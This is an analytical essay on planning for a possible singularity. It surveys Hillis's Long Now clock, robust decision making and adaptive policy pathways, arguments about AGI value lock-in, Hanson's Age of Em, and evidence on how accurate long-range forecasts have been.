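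Anyone who refuses to look beyond a fixed date has a horizon that shrinks by one year every year. Someone who stopped at 2000 could see 37 years ahead in 1963 but only 7 in 1993. A fixed date for the singularity would have the same effect. In *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) blamed both the year 2000 and the Singularity for shortening people's view of the future. He called the three zeros of the year 2000 "a convenient barrier" against whatever comes next, and wrote that graphs of population, carbon dioxide and computer memory per dollar all seemed to soar towards an asymptote just after the turn of the century, which he called the Singularity.

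Hillis expected the round date to stop mattering. According to Remnick (1997), in *The Next Magic Kingdom, Future Perfect*, he thought that after a big party people would feel they had a blank sheet of paper in front of them and would shift to longer-term thinking. The survey that Tonn and colleagues published in 2006 supports this only weakly. Its respondents placed "the future" 15 years away on average, further than Hillis's seven years, but his figure was an impression, and nobody had asked similar people the same question in 1993.

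Hillis's remedy was a huge mechanical clock that would tick once a year and run for 10,000 years. He and Brand started the Long Now Foundation with several friends in 1996. The foundation wanted "both a mechanism and a myth" to encourage people to take responsibility for periods of centuries or more. It hoped the clock would do for thinking about time what photographs of the Earth from space had done for thinking about the environment. In an undated interview, Axel and Hillis discuss a version being built inside a mountain in Texas. It draws power from the difference between day and night temperatures and corrects itself by the sun at the summer solstice. At the time, about sixty tons of machinery, roughly half the total, were in place.

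The Foundation asserts that such icons change how people think, but the comparison with the photographs is an analogy and doesn't test that claim. Hillis cites his own experience. He told Axel that global warming had been very abstract to him until he had to allow for melting ice caps and the slowing of the Earth's rotation in the design. But he spent decades on that design, so a visit of a day or so may not affect others the same way. Thinking further ahead doesn't guarantee better conclusions either. Hillis now believes that people should store nuclear waste where their descendants can get at it, because it may become a valuable resource, but easy access would also make it possible for descendants to reach the waste by mistake.

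Hillis liked to tell a story about New College, Oxford, where someone supposedly planted oaks centuries in advance to replace the dining hall's beams. In his 1995 essay, the builder planted them in 1386 and carpenters used them in the nineteenth century. In the version he told Remnick, the beams went up in the sixteenth century and the college replaced them "several years ago". These inconsistencies make the story unreliable as evidence of how far ahead people once planned, though it is still a good parable.

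At the end of the essay, in a passage more relevant to the dispute about the singularity, Hillis wrote, "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it." He had accepted much of what Vinge said about the limits of imagination, and accepting it made him want to build something.

### Choosing a plan without a forecast

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the American research institute RAND, tried to supply a method for acting on concern about the future. They began with a complaint much like Hanson's. A long history of failed forecasts, they wrote, had encouraged a general belief that thinking about the far future is pointless. People who cared about it then found it hard to say so, because they couldn't connect their concern to any practical action. On this account, failed forecasts can discourage people as effectively as a declaration that the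 future is unknowable.

They also reported that governments modelled the national economy only a few quarters ahead, businesses called anything beyond a year strategic, and defence analysts rarely looked beyond 15 years. These short horizons can be explained without a singularity.

Their method, robust decision making, replaces the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions now would serve people's long-term interests. A strategy is robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. The work goes roughly like this:

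1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they would judge the results, and the ways these might be related.
2. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one guess about how the world works with one strategy.
3. Analysts choose a promising strategy and use the computer to search for futures in which it does badly.
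4. They revise the strategy, often by allowing it to change as new information arrives, and search again.
5. They invent surprises, add them to the scenarios and repeat the test. If some futures still defeat the strategy, the decision makers can see what they are betting on when they adopt it.

Lempert and colleagues tried this approach on the problem of making economic growth environmentally sustainable over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the many interested groups. None of the fixed near-term strategies, which ranged from continuing current policy to a crash effort, proved robust. Lempert and colleagues eventually chose a strategy that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy each year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. It performed well under four different value systems. They did not offer it as advice, because the model lacked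 the necessary detail and the actual interested groups had not taken part.

A small table shows how a strategy can win without anyone estimating probabilities. Suppose a government has a fund to spend and doesn't know when, or whether, a singularity will come. It can bet on the event by spending everything on precautions, bet against it by spending everything on roads and pensions, or hedge by doing some of both. The payoffs are invented for illustration. Regret, in brackets, is the difference between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future.

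| Plan | Event comes soon | Event comes late | Event never comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 100 (0) | 10 (50) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| Bet against it | 0 (100) | 60 (0) | 80 (0) | 100 |
| Hedge | 70 (30) | 50 (10) | 60 (20) | 30 |

Hedging never does much worse than the best plan in any of the three futures, though it is never the best plan itself. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small should hedge, whatever it thinks about the odds. Hedging also does well for people who are willing to give odds. If the event has probability *p* of coming soon and the other two futures are equally likely, hedging has the highest expected payoff when *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.63.

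A well-known flaw of the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which plan it recommends. Suppose a fourth plan has payoffs of −20, 0 and 170. The best payoff if the event never comes is now 170 instead of 80, so the largest regret from hedging rises to 110. The largest regret from betting against the event is still 100, and the new plan's is 120. Under the rule, the government should now bet against the event, although it has learned nothing about its original plans. Looking at performance across many futures, as Lempert and colleagues did, gives a fuller picture than a single worst figure.

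A more serious limit is that filling in the table requires claims about how the plans would turn out. A person who accepts the strong unknowability claim can't justify writing 100 or 70 under "Event comes soon". If she expects the same aftermath whatever the government does, all three entries in that column should be equal, apart from any benefits that arrive before the event. The regrets in that column then disappear, and if most of the payoffs under "Event comes late" also arrive before the event, betting against it becomes the best plan. She would then prepare only for futures in which the singularity comes late or not at all, much as Vinge did in 2007.

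In *Shaping the Future* (2005), Popper, Lempert and Bankes put most weight on flexible policies that contain their own mechanisms for changing. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water-management researcher, and her colleagues developed this idea in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners using adaptive pathways work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then map the measures that could follow it. Suppose a city's dykes can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise and a storm barrier could cope with a metre. The city can prepare without knowing when the rise will reach half a metre, as long as it keeps the barrier's site free, watches the water level and starts building early enough.

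The same reasoning could apply to machines. Requiring people to check a machine's work by hand is adequate only while they can follow the work, so they should have another safeguard ready before they lose that ability. But the method works only if conditions change slowly enough for people to notice and switch safeguards. Just as a city can't build a barrier during a flood, people might have no time to switch during a very fast transition.

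### What could last through the event

Another approach is to ask which features of the present could persist through the event. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman did this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. They argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or goals in full detail, and to run institutions that pursued it for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

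Their argument starts from the reasons institutions change. Leaders die, successors want different things, subordinates disobey, people forget or reinterpret the founders' intentions, and outsiders invade. Digital minds need not age and can be copied exactly. An institution staffed by such minds could keep copies of the original ones and consult them in any dispute about what the founders meant. If it also had no serious rivals, little could force it to change.

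Copying matters so much because independent errors are easy to correct. Suppose a stored record has a 1% chance of corruption in any century. A single copy has practically no chance of surviving a million years intact, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Now suppose there are eleven copies, and once a century a machine compares them and restores any that disagree with the majority. The record is in danger only if at least six go wrong in the same century, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over a million years, the total risk is about four in a million. (This assumes that nothing damages many copies at once, as a war or a sabotaged repair program might.)

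In 1998 Bostrom thought it obvious that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values. Finnveden and colleagues explained how it could. But they showed only that this kind of lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is or which values would prevail. They also had to assume that people can build machines that reliably pursue the goals they are given. And preserving a rule perfectly doesn't settle how to apply it. For example, a founder's stored mind might answer a question about an unfamiliar situation differently depending on who described the situation.

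William MacAskill took the argument further in a 2025 paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary for Forethought, lists developments that could make early choices last, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident that they will.

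MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds the idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to find ways to stay in power for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. If it has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If every period lasted only ten years, it would face that risk more than a thousand times over the same span and would almost certainly fall. The steady loss of influence that makes preparation look hopeless over very long times may therefore not occur.

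A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's summary argued that a single culture could dominate one star system but not many, because the distances would make messages too slow to stop the systems drifting apart. This is a good objection to rule from a centre, but a weaker one if the settlers all carry the same error-corrected instructions. MacAskill also points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. The original division of territory might then remain even if cultures drifted apart.

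People can use long-horizon analysis without being able to picture the aftermath of a transformative event. It helps them focus on decisions that may be hard to reverse, such as who will control the first superhuman machines. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill recommends keeping options open and, ideally, spending centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. But keeping everyone from settling the stars during those centuries would take a very powerful authority, which might itself be hard to remove.

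### One assumption worked out in detail

Hanson complained in 1998 that too few people were trying to analyse the world after the singularity. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) analyses one version of it. He assumed that people will learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working emulation of it, or "em", on a computer. He then used standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what a society of ems would be like.

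Hanson's analysis of wages shows how he reasoned. Suppose an em can earn $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who owns suitable hardware can profit by making another copy. As the number of workers grows, competition pushes wages down, and copying stops being profitable only when an hour's work pays little more than the $1 it costs. Hanson therefore expected most ems to earn close to subsistence wages, even though the economy might double every month or so. He expected the era to last perhaps a year or two by the calendar. A typical em might run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so to the ems it would seem to last a thousand years or more.

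This account describes in detail an aftermath that many people considered indescribable, and readers can dispute particular points in it. For example, someone who thinks governments would tax or limit copying can work out what would happen to wages in that case. The account also stops where Hanson's theories no longer apply. He said little about what would follow the age of em, which fits his earlier image of a view fading into fog.

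The main objection to Hanson's analysis is that it assumes brain emulations will arrive before other machines of human ability, which looks much less likely than it did in 2016. Engineers have since trained neural networks that can do a great deal of skilled work, while nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Some of his conclusions may still hold. His wage argument depends on cheap copying, so it applies to any software that can replace a worker, but his claims about how emulations would feel, make friends or spend their leisure depend on their having human minds.

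That dependence raises a doubt about the method. Social science describes people, so it is easiest to apply to a future whose inhabitants are copies of people. An analyst who chooses the assumption that best suits the available theory may be studying the future that is easiest to analyze rather than the most likely one. Hanson could fairly reply that this is better than studying no future at all, provided that others examine the futures that are harder to analyze.

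### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little reason to trust any of these analyses if long-range forecasts have usually been worthless. To find out whether they have, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts covering ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

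Some forecasts were clear enough to judge. One from 1980 was for a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and one from 1972 was for a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million in the same year. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370, so both forecasts were slightly too high. Many others were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but nobody can say whether the forecasters would have counted it.

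Even clear forecasts rarely came with a probability, which makes them hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but overconfident if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser also found few simple methods to compare the forecasts with, and few signs that anyone had planned to check them. This record doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails, because most people who tried it didn't track their accuracy.

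*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change and which would lose territory to secession. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Some of the forecasters were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists.

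The researchers used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table also gives the score for assigning every country the average rate of change, which is hard to beat because nobody knew that rate in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Average rate for every country |
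|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, describes the specialists' success over this period as the surprise finding. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

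Forecasters found it hard to judge how risk builds up over time. A 10% chance of an event in each five-year period implies a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was at least 10% gave a lower 25-year estimate than the same calculation would produce.

The study supports little more than the claim that some long-range forecasts beat chance. The samples were small, participants spent only about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Still, the results are enough to refute the claim that all forecasting fails after a few years.

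These successes depended on conditions staying much the same. In 1997, a forecaster could know which governments wanted a nuclear bomb, which could build one and who was trying to stop them. That knowledge was still useful in 2006, when North Korea carried out its first test, because the states and their rivalries had changed little and the physics was the same. A transformative event could make such knowledge useless, so success in a calm period is weak evidence of how well people can forecast what follows such an event.

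In the same data, the nuclear specialists in 1997 put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' combined score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the generalists. Experts who expect continuity will usually score well until it ends. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's view of a singularity, whether they dismiss it or predict it.

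### Compared with scenario planning

Scenario planning requires some imagination and the attention of a few busy people, and it produces a handful of stories they can remember and argue about. Robust decision making requires a model, data and analysts who can use them, but it can show the particular conditions under which a plan fails. For example, a scenario team might tell a minister that her policy does badly when growth is slow, while analysts running a thorough search might find that it fails only when growth is slow and clean technology stays expensive. The second finding is more useful if she wants to repair the policy.

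Lempert and colleagues argued that any small set of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. But a million scenarios from one model vary only in the ways its builders allowed. A model of economic growth without thinking machines will never produce a singularity, however often it runs, unless someone thinks to add them. Lempert and colleagues therefore asked people to invent surprises, which scenario planners may be better suited to do. Stories are also more persuasive. Wack had trouble getting Shell's managers to act on a few vivid scenarios, and a chart of several thousand computer runs would probably have persuaded them even less.

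The work on lock-in and ems requires more theory than scenario planning or robust decision making. Those methods need estimates of how each plan would turn out, and analysts like Finnveden and Hanson try to provide some of the reasoning behind the estimates. For instance, a government could use the lock-in argument to justify assigning a high value to plans that keep power divided, but it would then be relying on the argument's assumptions about what machines can do.

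These methods can't account for a possibility that nobody has thought of, except by favouring plans that are easy to change. They also can't help someone who refuses to say that any plan would make the aftermath better or worse. She could still accept Hillis's clock, since its inventor also admits that he can't imagine the future, but she couldn't use it to decide what to do.
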